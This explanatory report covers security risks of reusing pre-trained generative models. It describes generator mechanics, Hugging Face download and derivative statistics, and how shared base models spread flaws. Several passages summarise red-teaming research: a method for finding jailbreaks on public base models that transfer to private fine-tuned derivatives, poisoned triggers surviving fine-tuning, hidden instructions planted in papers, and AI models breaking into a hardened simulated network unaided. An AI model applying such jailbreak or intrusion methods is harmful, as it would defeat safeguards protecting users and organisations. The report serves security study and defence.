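# Security risks of reusing pre-trained generative models

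## What a pre-trained generative model is and how it gets reused

A deep generative model, or generator, is a neural network trained on examples to produce new data of the same kind, such as images, text, audio, computer code or scientific measurements. Training adjusts the network's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, until its outputs resemble the examples. The weights then stay fixed, and anyone with a copy can run the model without repeating the training. A pre-trained model is one that someone else has trained and a developer reuses, either as it is or after some adaptation.

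### A generator as a function

A generator is a function, x = G(z, c), where x is the output, such as a picture. The condition c is the request, such as the class label "dog" or a written prompt, though some generators have no condition. The latent vector z is a list of numbers, usually random, that lets the same request produce different pictures. The random numbers come from the prior, a probability distribution that the developer fixes before training. The prior is usually the standard normal distribution, the bell curve centered on zero.

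*The Devil is in the GAN* (Rawat, Levacher and Sinn, 2021) states that training aims to make G(z) follow the distribution of the real data when the latent vector z follows the prior. This aim does not constrain what G returns for latent vectors that come from anywhere else.

Four families of generator fit the formula. One is the generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains two networks against each other. The generator G turns z into a sample, and the discriminator D receives real and generated samples and estimates the probability that each is real. Training adjusts the discriminator's weights to raise E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))], where E is an average over many samples, and adjusts the generator's weights to lower it. When neither network improves any further, the developer can discard the discriminator and keep the generator, which turns a latent vector into an image in a single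 pass. *Adversarial Out-domain Examples for Generative Models* (Pasquini, Mingione and Bernaschi, 2019) tested GANs that took latent vectors of 100 to 512 numbers, drawn from either a normal prior or a uniform prior between −1 and 1. The conditional versions took a class label as c.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) also has two networks, but they cooperate. The encoder compresses an image into a short latent vector, and the decoder rebuilds the image from it. Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2021) explain in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Generative Models on Data* that training penalizes both the difference between the original and rebuilt images and any drift of the latent vectors away from the prior. Because of the second penalty, the decoder can work alone after training. A user draws z from the prior and decodes it into a plausible new image. In conditional versions, the decoder also receives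 c. If the software keeps the encoder, for example to compress or edit images, the encoder computes z from whatever image the user supplies, so z is no longer random.

Diffusion models, which many current image generators use, start from noise and remove it in steps. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a forward process that gradually turns data into noise and a learned process that reverses it, settling coarse structure first and details later. The starting noise corresponds to z. The prompt corresponds to c and steers every step, a technique known as guidance. DDPM, an early version, adds fresh noise at each step, so the same starting noise can lead to very different pictures, and z has to include the noise from every step. The sampling method in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2020), known as DDIM, leaves out the fresh noise, so the starting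 noise alone determines the image. DDIM can also be run in reverse, from image to noise. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021) used this to find starting noise that closely reproduces a given real photograph.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each position, the network takes in the prompt and the text so far and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Most modern serving software then picks the token by the "Gumbel-max trick", according to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025). The software draws one random number per vocabulary entry from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, multiplies it by a setting called the temperature, adds it to the score and takes the token with the highest total. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) uses this to write image models and language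 models as the same function of a query (here the prompt, c) and noise (here all the random numbers together, z). At temperature zero the noise has no effect, and the output depends on the prompt alone.

Suppose a language model has a vocabulary of three words, and for the prompt "The coin landed on" it computes scores of 1.0 for "heads", 0.5 for "tails" and −2.0 for "edge". At temperature 1, these correspond to probabilities of about 60%, 37% and 3%. If the random draw z is 0.2, 1.1 and 0.3, the totals are 1.2, 1.6 and −1.7, so the model prints "tails", and it will do so every time z has those values. Someone who can supply z might instead choose 0, 0 and 4. With the same weights and prompt, the totals become 1.0, 0.5 and 2.0, and the model prints "edge", which random sampling would produce only about 3% of the time. Once the weights and prompt are fixed, z determines the output, so anyone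 who can choose z can control what the model prints. An image generator differs mainly in scale. Its z holds hundreds or thousands of numbers, so a person who wants a particular picture has to use a computer to search for them.

In practice, the output may be only almost fixed, because computers round their results, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions, which varies with the hardware and with how busy a server is. When Karvonen and colleagues ran the same language model in two places from the same random seed (the number from which software computes all its other random numbers), over 98% of the tokens matched exactly. Users also can't usually choose z, because a typical online service accepts a prompt and draws z itself. But Pasquini and colleagues point to web applications that run the generator on the visitor's own device to reduce the load on the server, and there the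 visitor can set z to anything.

### Why people reuse models

Rawat and colleagues gave three reasons for taking a generator from a third party: computing power, data and skill. Their example of an expensive model was StyleGAN, which produces photorealistic faces and took up to 40 days of computing on a GPU, the type of chip that does most of this work. Newer models can take far more computing power. Alibaba's *Z-Image* (2025), an image model with 6 billion weights, took 314,000 GPU-hours, or roughly 13,000 GPU days, on much faster chips. That would cost about $628,000 at rental prices, which the Alibaba team presents as cheap for such a model.

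Some generative models take less compute to train. The image model in *Know, then Draw* (2026) needed about 6,600 GPU-hours, or 275 GPU-days. But it uses Qwen3-4B, an existing language model whose weights the developers left unchanged, to interpret prompts, so part of the saving comes from reuse.

Large language models cost far more to train. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that xAI used 246 million GPU-hours and spent $490 million to train Grok 4, although the estimate rests partly on vague public statements. The training run is also only part of the total cost. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found that the runs behind released models made up about 10% of research computing costs at OpenAI, 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. A user who downloads finished weights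 avoids all of these costs.

Data and skill are harder to price. The *Z-Image* team used large in-house collections of copyrighted pictures and built its own software to remove duplicates, filter out poor images and write captions. In an earlier study, Epoch AI estimated that research staff accounted for 29–49% of the cost of developing frontier models. These demands may help explain why companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, while universities on their own produced one.

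Adapting a model, in contrast, can take very little compute. *BYOD* (2026) describes how to convert Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that Meta released, so that it generates text by diffusion. The conversion took 3.2 GPU-hours, while training LLaDA, another diffusion language model, from scratch took 130,000. The two figures are not quite comparable because the first excludes Meta's original training of Llama, but developers who reuse Llama don't have to repeat that training.

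### Routes of reuse

The simplest way to reuse a model is through a hosted service. The provider keeps the weights on its own servers, and the customer's software sends a prompt and receives an output, usually through a programming interface (API). This was the most common form of release in the Stanford HAI count, with 45 of the 95 models. The customer has to trust the provider to run the model it advertises, and that trust can be misplaced even without bad intent. Karvonen and colleagues cite a comparison of companies that host the open model Kimi K2, in which some companies' versions were only 61–72% similar to the reference version in how they called external tools.

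Alternatively, the user downloads the weights, often from a model hub (a public site such as Hugging Face), and runs them on a private machine. A good home computer can run the fast version of *Z-Image*, which fits in less than 16 gigabytes of graphics memory. But users can have the weights without knowing how they were produced. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025.

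Many users go further and make a derivative, a new model built from the old one. In fine-tuning, the developer continues the training on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Diao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a much larger model's solutions to mathematics problems, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, rose from 44% to 73%. The computing time needed varies with the method. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) reports that fine-tuning one downloaded image model with reinforcement learning took about 2,000 GPU-hours with one method and about 90 with a newer one.

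An adapter is a small add-on to a model, trained while the original weights stay fixed. Much of a network consists of large tables of weights, and an adapter adds a correction to each chosen table. The correction is the product of two thin tables, whose shorter dimension is called the rank. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 entries, a rank-32 correction takes about 262,000 new numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the original table. The adapter is therefore a small file that people can share separately from the base model. *The Quadratic Geometry of Flow Matching* (2026) describes a rank-32 adapter for the image model FLUX.1-dev that took an estimated 14 to 21 hours to train on a single GPU.

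Merging combines weights by arithmetic. A developer can permanently add an adapter's correction to the base model, which then runs as fast as it did without the adapter. A developer can also average two models that different people fine-tuned from the same base, in the hope of getting both sets of abilities. This requires no further training and no access to either model's training data.

Quantization means storing each weight with fewer bits. A model with 6 billion weights takes up 12 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 3 gigabytes at 4 bits. The rounded model behaves much like the original but does not compute exactly the same function. Karvonen and colleagues devised a test that, with the random seed known, could distinguish a 4-bit copy from the full model almost without error after 300 tokens of output.

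These routes are often combined. For example, a model on a hub may be a quantized merge of two fine-tuned versions of a base model that the uploader did not help train.

### White-box access, black-box access and adversarial examples

How a model is reused also determines how much an outsider can learn about it. A hosted service normally gives its customers black-box access, meaning they can only send inputs and see the outputs. A model on a public hub gives white-box access, meaning anyone can get the weights, including people who want to attack products built on the model.

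Someone who has the weights can compute the gradient, which is how the output would change if each number in the input were increased slightly. They can then search for a harmful input by calculation instead of guesswork. Black-box access makes attacks harder but still possible. Diao and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, mention researchers who trained a substitute for a hidden image classifier using only its answers, then used the substitute to find inputs that also fooled the original. Others recovered part of the weights of commercial language models through well-chosen queries.

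An adversarial example is an input that looks ordinary to whoever checks it but was built to make a model err. In the standard illustration, which Sun and colleagues repeat, a classifier (a network that sorts images into categories) correctly labels a photograph of a panda, then labels it a gibbon after a change too faint for a person to notice.

This happens largely because many small changes add up. For small changes, the score for "gibbon" behaves roughly like a weighted sum of the pixel values. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 values. If the attacker moves each value by one hundredth in the direction that raises the score, and the average weight is also one hundredth, each change adds only 0.0001. Together they add 15, which may well be enough to change the label. Random noise of the same strength would mostly cancel out, so the attacker uses the gradient to choose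 the direction of each change.

The idea needs some adjustment for generators. A generator has no correct label to miss, so an error means an output its owner did not intend. An attacker can also interfere in more places. Sun and colleagues distinguish adversarial images, which an attacker feeds to an encoder, from adversarial latent vectors, which go straight into the generating network. The requirement to look ordinary also means something different for a latent vector, because nobody can judge a list of several hundred random-looking numbers by eye. Pasquini and colleagues therefore replace the human observer with a statistical test, and count a latent vector as ordinary if the test cannot tell it from a genuine draw from the prior.

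## Who depends on pre-trained generators

Software developers, researchers and companies build on pre-trained generators. They use the output for different purposes, so a misbehaving model harms each group differently.

### Developers

Developers write code with generators and also build them into products. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, received 30,903 responses from 169 countries to its yearly survey, *Developer Survey 2026* (2026). About 66% of those who answered the question on AI use coding assistants or agents, which are programs that let a language model carry out a series of steps, such as editing files and running tests. About 17% use no AI tools, according to TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout*, so about 83% use at least one. The share who use AI tools was 44% in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's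 *A look back before we look forward* (2026).

The 2026 figure is not quite comparable with the earlier ones because Stack Overflow changed its question. Until 2025 it asked about AI tools in the "development process", and in 2026 about AI tools or agents in the respondent's "role at work". The respondents are also not a random sample, because Stack Overflow recruits them mainly through its own website, blog and email list, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026). JetBrains, which sells programming tools, got a higher figure when it surveyed 28,945 developers in 2026. Among those with jobs, 96% use at least one AI tool at work, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察：JetBrains 称 55% 受访者认为 AI 提高其创造力* (2026).

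At Uber, agents handle more than 70% of change requests, which are proposed edits to the company's code. Libnanews' *Developers* adds that agents do not necessarily write 70% of the code, because these requests vary greatly in size, and that engineers still approve some steps.

A coding model that misbehaves can put a security hole into a program. The program may still pass its tests and do what customers expect, so the hole can go unnoticed until an attacker finds it. Developers know they need to check. In the Stack Overflow survey, 48% trust AI output when they can easily verify it, and only 6.6% trust it for important decisions at work. But subtle security flaws are hard to find, and checking takes time. In the JetBrains survey, 58% of developers have to spend more time reviewing what AI produces. It helps that most developers don't use AI on running systems. In Stack Overflow's *The results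 of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot such systems, compared with 67% who use it to write code in areas they know well.

When a model is built into a product, often nobody checks its output before users see it. If a shop's website passes each customer's question to a rented language model and displays the answer, the customer is the first person to see a wrong price or an invented refund policy.

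### Researchers

Fewer figures exist for researchers. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports an April 2026 poll in which about half of academic researchers used AI agents (28% daily, 9% weekly and 12% monthly or less often). Researchers who answer polls on a programming site probably write more code than most scientists, so the share across all of science may well be lower.

In its March review of the models on its site, Hugging Face (2026) lists protein folding, molecular dynamics (simulating how atoms move), drug discovery and data analysis as growing uses of open models. It adds that the science teams at the leading AI companies still work mostly on finding relevant literature.

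The damage from a bad output depends largely on whether an experiment follows. A chemist might use a generator to propose molecules likely to bind to a certain protein, then make and test the most promising ones in the laboratory. If the proposals are useless, the chemist loses time and money, but the tests reveal the problem. In simulation, a generator can approximate the results of a slow physics program much faster. The researcher may have nothing to compare the output with, and could mistake a consistent error in the model for a real physical effect.

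Synthetic training data can pass a generator's errors on to other models. Suppose a hospital has only 40 scans of a rare tumor, so it uses a generator to produce 4,000 more and trains a detector on them. If the generator always draws the tumor with a sharp edge, the detector may learn to look for sharp edges and miss real tumors with blurred ones. The hospital may no longer be using the generator by then, which makes the cause hard to trace.

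Scientists also use language models to summarize and review papers. A model that misses a statistical flaw could help a bad paper get published, and whoever wrote the paper might even have hidden instructions for the model in the text.

### Companies and public bodies

Many companies download open models and run them on their own machines. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* attributes this to lower costs, data privacy and the ability to inspect and modify the model. Governments have similar reasons. According to Hugging Face, open models let them fine-tune on local data under their own laws and depend less on foreign cloud providers.

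*Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026) reports that Hugging Face used a Chinese model to investigate after American models broke into its systems in 2026. If a model misread the evidence in such an investigation, staff could close the case while the intruder still had access.

The number of companies that depend on pre-trained generators is hard to estimate. More than 30% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, have verified Hugging Face accounts, but a company can have an account without running any model from the site. The dependence is clearer at Thinking Machines, an AI startup that built all the model options in its product Tinker on open weights.

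Most use of language models still goes through closed services. The Open Source Initiative cites a Mozilla report in which open models account for 20% of usage, measured in tokens. Hub statistics therefore leave out most of the people who depend on pre-trained generators, but they are the most detailed record of which models people reuse.

### Models on the hub

Hugging Face had 13 million users and more than 2 million public models by its March 2026 count. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found 2,669,509 public model repositories (the folders in which uploaders publish models) on February 28, 2026. Most attract little interest. Wu and colleagues excluded repositories less than six months old, which left 1,935,844, and then those under 300 mebibytes, which often contained no model files. Of the remaining 967,002, only 66,909 had at least two "likes" from users.

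Downloads are just as uneven. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at Hugging Face, analyzed the company's download records from June 2020 to August 2025. The 200 most downloaded models of each of the 265 weeks, 2,875 different models in all, accounted for 49.6% of downloads. These were about one in 650 of the models on the hub at the time. Hugging Face attributes the 49.6% to only 200 models, or 0.01% of the total, and the Open Source Initiative repeats the claim, which probably rests on a misreading of the study. More than half of all models had fewer than 200 downloads each and together made up 2.4% of downloads. Because downloads are so concentrated, a flaw in one popular model can reach a great many users.

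These totals also include many models that generate nothing. In a snapshot from *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), the most downloaded model was a classifier that detects explicit pictures. In the all-time ranking by Longpre and colleagues, the top four models locate objects in images or turn text and pictures into numbers for other software to use. The first generator, the image model Stable Diffusion XL, is fifth with 1.4% of downloads. But among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, the language model DeepSeek-R1 leads with 2.8%.

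The two kinds overlap because generators often contain other networks. CLIP, fourth in the all-time ranking, matches pictures with text, but early versions of Stable Diffusion also use it to process prompts. Some of its downloads therefore come from people who want to generate images.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) has the best count for generators alone, tracking about 1,500 language models and leaving out classifiers and image generators. By March 2026, Alibaba's Qwen family had 942 million downloads, about twice as many as Meta's Llama family. In February 2026 alone, people and programs downloaded Qwen models 154 million times, compared with 71 million for the next eight developers combined. About three quarters of all downloads in the study were of models with fewer than 10 billion weights, which are small enough for a single GPU.

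Google's models were downloaded 418 million times in 2026 and Meta's 227 million times, according to a further Hugging Face analysis published on August 14, 2026, and reported in The Straits Times' *Alibaba’s AI models reach 3 billion downloads, outpacing Meta and Google*. The 3 billion in the headline is Alibaba's own figure for the previous six months. That would average 500 million a month, over three times what Lambert and Brand measured in February, so Alibaba may be counting differently or including other download sites.

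### Model family trees

A model's family tree consists of the model, its derivatives, their derivatives, and so on. Laufer and colleagues traced such trees through 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, using tags in which uploaders state which model they started from and what they did to it. A merged model has two or more parents, so families with merges are strictly networks, not trees. The image generator FLUX.1-dev had more direct derivatives than any other model.

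One example is Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM. Its family tree spans five generations and includes 146 derivatives. Eighteen of these come directly from the original: five fine-tuned versions and 13 quantized ones. The other 128 all descend from two of the fine-tuned versions. A person who picks a Granite derivative at random will therefore most likely get one that at least two developers have modified since IBM released the original.

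Users also tend to know less about models further down a tree. Laufer and colleagues found that model cards, the pages that describe what a model does and how to use it, get shorter from parent to child and rely more on templates and automatically generated text. A third of all models have no card. The trees depend on honest and complete tags, so a derivative is missing from its family if its uploader does not name its parent.

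Estimates of the number of Qwen derivatives vary by source and definition. Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 in March 2026, or over 200,000 including every model tagged Qwen. Its August analysis put the number above 150,000, according to 钛媒体's *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起* (2026), while Alibaba claims more than 300,000. Lambert and Brand use a stricter definition that excludes derivatives with five downloads or fewer and copies that uploaders only converted for use on home computers. By this measure, Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026.

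Derivatives and repackaged copies also account for a large share of downloads. In data from Longpre and colleagues on models created in the year to August 2025, lmstudio-community had the largest share of downloads of any uploader, at 16.4%, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek and 4.6% for Qwen's official account. This group compresses other developers' models so that they run on ordinary computers. Two other groups in the top ten, comfy and mlx-community, also mainly convert existing models, and the three together had 24.4% of downloads. The total share for derivatives and copies must be higher, because many individual uploaders do the same and some official releases are derivatives.

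### What a download count measures

Download counts do not measure how many people use a model. Lambert and Brand explain that Hugging Face's public count includes any request to the address that serves a model's files, whether it comes from a person or a program. Developers often run automated tests after each change to their code, and these tests may download a model every time. For example, tests of vLLM, a program for running language models, download OPT-125M, an old model that hardly anyone uses otherwise.

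A small company that runs such a test 50 times a day, downloading the model afresh each time, would add 1,500 downloads in 30 days even if no one used the model. A bank that downloads another model once, copies it to its own servers and offers it to 100,000 employees would add only one. Cloud providers that keep their own copies cause the same undercount.

Longpre and colleagues used Hugging Face's internal records to correct for some of this. They counted at most one download per user per day, which would reduce the 1,500 downloads in the example to 30. For some rankings, they also counted only downloads within a year of a model's release, because they assumed that later ones come largely from outdated software. This probably also excludes some real users of older models. Neither correction addresses the case of the bank.

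Attackers can also inflate the count to make a malicious model look popular, as happened with a fake OpenAI repository. Derivative counts can also be manipulated. Lambert and Brand attribute a jump in their June 2024 figures mostly to spam, which got past their minimum-download filter.

Models rank somewhat differently on other measures of popularity. Among the 66,909 models that Wu and colleagues kept, the rank correlation between monthly downloads and likes was 0.36, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Lambert and Brand also looked at OpenRouter, a service that passes prompts on to many hosted models and counts the tokens. Its data confirm the general shift toward Chinese models, but with DeepSeek ahead of Qwen. Meta's share on OpenRouter fell from 37% in January 2025 to zero a year later, although its Llama models remain among the most downloaded on Hugging Face.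 OpenRouter's figures cover only the ten most used open models each month, so the zero means only that no Llama model was among them.

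## Why reuse can turn one flaw into many

The main security argument about reuse has four premises:

1. Many users depend on a small number of models.
2. Users cannot tell by inspecting a model's weights what it will do.
3. An attacker can study a public model at leisure, and attacks found on it often work on its derivatives or on other models.
4. Flaws in a base model pass to its derivatives.

When many companies reuse the same model, one flaw or one attack can reach many users. This matters even if reused models have no more flaws than others. Suppose 100 companies each train their own model, and each model independently has a 1% chance of failing badly in a given year. On average, one company a year has a bad failure, and more than five fail in the same year only about once in 2,000 years. If all 100 companies use the same model, also with a 1% chance of failing, the average is still one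 company a year, but all 100 fail together about once a century. If one bank's assistant gives out account details, customers can move to another bank, but switching doesn't help if every bank uses the same model.

### Many users depend on few models

About 0.15% of the models on Hugging Face accounted for half of all downloads. Use of closed models is concentrated too. Closed services handle about 80% of language-model usage, and only a handful of companies provide the leading ones. A company that switches from a downloaded Llama model to a closed service to avoid this concentration may well share its model with more users than before.

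So the premise covers rented models too, though the consequences of a flaw differ. A provider that keeps the weights on its own servers can hide them from attackers, watch for misuse and repair the model for all customers at once. OpenAI trains its models to refuse prohibited requests for help with hacking, sets stricter limits for accounts it considers risky and monitors high-risk users more closely. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks, prompts meant to get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of hacking requests, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

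Someone who downloads a model gets the trained refusals but no account limits or monitoring. The publisher also can't repair copies already on other people's machines. If Meta found a flaw in a Llama model, it could release a corrected version, but every company with a derivative model would have to hear about it, download the new weights and repeat its own fine-tuning and tests.

A hosted service can spread a mistake just as quickly as a repair. If a provider's update makes the model worse at spotting fraud, every customer gets the worse model at the same time. A downloaded copy, by contrast, changes only when its owner changes it.

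### Users cannot tell what the weights will do

A programmer who reads source code may find the line that sends passwords to an attacker. But a model's weights are billions of numbers that mean nothing individually, and no known method turns them into a full description of what the model does. Documentation helps only a little, because many models have no model card, and Laufer and colleagues found that half of the existing cards are shorter than about 240 words.

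The remaining option is to test the model. If a tester tries 10,000 randomly chosen ordinary prompts and sees no failure, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.03% of such prompts cause one. This is useful for predicting accidents, but an attacker does not choose prompts at random. Testing every prompt is also infeasible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 prompts of just ten tokens.

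The usual reply is that popular models get the most scrutiny, so somebody will find a flaw even if most users never could. This is a strong argument. OpenAI had people inside and outside the company look for jailbreaks in GPT-6 Astra, and it checks that jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing no longer work. Few companies could test a model of their own as thoroughly. If scrutiny cuts the yearly chance of failure in the example from 1% to 0.2%, the average number of failures falls by 80%.

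A flaw that survives scrutiny can still reach all 100 companies. Scrutiny also goes mostly to well-known original models, while many people download versions that someone else has fine-tuned or compressed. When researchers publish a weakness in an open model, attackers can read about it too, often before users have replaced their copies.

### Attacks on a public model often work on others

An attacker who downloads a model can try millions of inputs on a private computer, where no provider can notice the attempts or close the attacker's account. The inputs that succeed are useful only if they transfer, meaning they also work on the model the victim runs.

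Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, tested whether jailbreaks transfer from public base models to private models derived from them. They fine-tuned eight open chat models with 7 to 13 billion weights, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, each on five datasets that covered general instructions, mathematics and programming. They assumed an attacker who has the base model's weights and knows that the victim's model comes from it, but cannot query the victim's model before the attack. The attacker's goal was to find jailbreaks for 100 harmful requests.

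The method relies on hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of a language model computes while it processes a prompt. The attacker first fine-tunes a few stand-in models from the same base model and records which jailbreaks work on both the base and the stand-ins. A simple classifier then learns which patterns in the base model's hidden states are associated with jailbreaks that transfer. Finally, a search program makes many small edits to new prompts and keeps the edits that move the hidden states toward these patterns.

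Tan and colleagues counted a success only when a prompt worked on both the base model and the fine-tuned target. The average success rate was 76%, ranging from 63% for derivatives of Llama 2 13B to 89% for those of DeepSeek 7B. GCG, an older gradient-based method, reached 9% to 40% when the researchers ran it on the base model, and 30% to 70% even with full access to the fine-tuned target. The high rates therefore depend partly on the new search method, not only on how similar the models are.

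To measure the effect of similarity, the researchers also attacked derivatives with prompts developed on unrelated base models. These prompts usually succeeded less often than those from the matching base, but the success rate still exceeded 60% for many pairs of models. Prompts developed on Llama 2 13B transferred poorly, with an average success rate of about 37% on other model families. An attacker who guesses the wrong base may still succeed quite often.

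These were small models by current standards, and the researchers fine-tuned them on public datasets. Each attack used the other four derivatives in the experiment as stand-ins for the target, and these probably resembled it more than an outsider's stand-ins would. A real product may also filter prompts and answers.

*ContextualJailbreak* (2026) used a search program to develop conversations that jailbroke an open model, then replayed them unchanged through the public interfaces of closed models from other developers. On GPT-5, 28 of 40 attacks succeeded by the looser of two criteria, but only seven did by the stricter one. Between open models, an attack could transfer more easily from model A to model B than from B to A. Attacks developed on larger open models tended to transfer better.

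Attacks often transfer only partially, but an attacker can usually try again. In Tan and colleagues' test, GCG prompts from the base model worked 22% of the time on average. At that rate, five independent attempts would include at least one success about 71% of the time. In practice the chance is lower, because a model that resists one prompt is more likely to resist similar ones, and a hosted service may block the account after the second or third attempt. Partial transfer therefore protects a well-monitored service much better than it protects a thousand small websites that run the same model without monitoring.

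### Derivatives keep flaws of their base

When an insurance company fine-tunes a model on claims, nothing in the training pushes the model to respond differently to a jailbreak that isn't in the data. An adapter leaves all the original weights in place, and quantization only rounds them. These changes are unlikely to remove most of the model's weaknesses.

Tan and colleagues measured how much each kind of change helps. They fine-tuned all eight base models on a dataset of general instructions, then varied the method or modified the result. One variation added reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's preferences between answers and is often used to make models refuse harmful requests.

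| How the researchers made the derivative | Average success of attacks from the base | Range across the eight bases |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, 16 bits per weight | 75% | 62–83% |
| Fine-tuning with an adapter | 77% | 66–85% |
| Fine-tuning, then RLHF | 67% | 54–76% |
| Fine-tuning, then quantization to 8 bits | 76% | 62–86% |
| Fine-tuning, then quantization to 4 bits | 74% | 57–82% |

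Only RLHF made a clear difference, and even then two thirds of the attacks still worked. The classifier's results also suggest that the weakness comes from the base model. Using only the base model's hidden states, the classifier predicted with about 75% accuracy or better whether a jailbreak would work on an unseen derivative of Llama 2 7B. This held even when that derivative specialized in mathematics and the classifier was trained only on non-mathematical ones. *Model Supply Chain Poisoning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that hidden triggers planted by an attacker can also survive fine-tuning.

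Inheritance can also benefit the user. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) compared models trained on one dataset with models trained on another dataset first. The earlier training raised an attack's success rate from 36% to 52% in one pairing, but lowered the same attack's success rate from 53% to 36% in another. A derivative's weaknesses depend on its whole training history, which its users often don't know.

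Common defenses did little against Tan and colleagues' attack. Across four of the model families, the average success rate without a defense was 75%. A filter for unnatural-sounding text left it unchanged, and the best existing defense, which alters the model's hidden states, reduced it to 59%. The researchers' own defense reduced it to 25%. In this defense, the developer secretly reorders and rescales the weights before fine-tuning, without changing any of the model's outputs. The rearranged model initially responds to attacks exactly as the original does, so the protection must come from how fine-tuning then changes it. An attacker who obtained the protected weights might be able to work out the rearrangement.

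A company could avoid inherited flaws by training its own model from scratch. That model would probably be weaker, since few companies can match the computing power and data of a leading developer, and fewer people would test it. It might also share some of the same flaws, since attacks transfer between model families with no common base, perhaps because developers use similar training data and methods. In-house models are private, so they are hard to compare directly with public ones, but for most companies a well-tested public model is likely to be safer. Companies that use one can still prepare for a shared failure, for example by requiring a person to approve any payment the model proposes.

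### Real attackers often use simpler means

Even if all four premises are true, attackers may have no reason to use such elaborate methods. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that real attackers get past machine-learning systems with simple tactics, and that security staff therefore give little priority to the attacks researchers study. The researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, and found no incident involving adversarial examples or gradients.

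Apruzzese and colleagues also obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector was unsure about some 9,000 pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. They examined a small number of the others and found decades-old tricks. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) reports that in a set of 100 such pages, 20 used cropping, 13 showed no logo and eight had patterned backgrounds. The researchers inferred these tactics from the pages because they could not ask the attackers.

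Attackers can also use expertise instead of calculation. In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a hidden detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on what they knew about phishing. The third-placed team submitted first and the winners last, so the attack with the fewest queries did not necessarily take the least working time. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, and only three gave a cost in dollars.

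Newer figures on cyberattacks in general are consistent with this. ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had* reports that, in data from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre for the year to August 2026, 88% of incidents among large organizations began in one of four familiar ways: phishing, misuse of valid accounts, flaws in public-facing applications, or flaws in remote services.

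This is good evidence about what attackers usually do, but it has gaps. The phishing sample contained only pages that made the detector unsure, so it would have missed any page built well enough for the detector to accept it confidently. In a 2023 talk, Apruzzese and colleagues said "We cannot prove it (yet)" about whether real attackers compute gradients. They also studied spam and phishing detectors, whose inner workings outsiders rarely see. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) gives such secrecy as a main reason why gradient attacks are impractical against network intrusion detectors. That reason is much weaker when the victim uses a model that anyone can download.

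An attacker can also search without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers attackers who try random changes and keep the best. Tan and colleagues' most successful attack on derivatives of Llama 2 7B worked much like this. It succeeded 66% to 78% of the time, compared with 52% to 65% for a version that used gradients. Both versions needed the base model's weights to read its hidden states. Simpler methods did worse in the same study. A well-known role-playing prompt succeeded at most 9% of the time, and a method that uses other languages succeeded 11% to 25% of the time, which might be enough for an attacker who needs only one success.

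Reuse lets an attacker spread the cost of finding an attack over many victims. Let F be the one-time cost of finding an attack on a shared model, n the number of victims it works on, c the cost of delivering it to each victim, and s the cost per victim of a simple attack. The search is worthwhile when F/n + c < s. If F is $5,000, c is $1 and s is $50, the search is worthwhile with 103 or more victims. Against a single company with its own model, the attack would cost $5,001, compared with $50 for the simple attack.

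### What AI agents change

AI agents that do skilled work cheaply could lower F. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defenses and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into the network without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Mathur reports 12 successful runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

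The models had to recover a stored form of an administrator's password from the research part of the network. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Human experts would charge far more for similar work.

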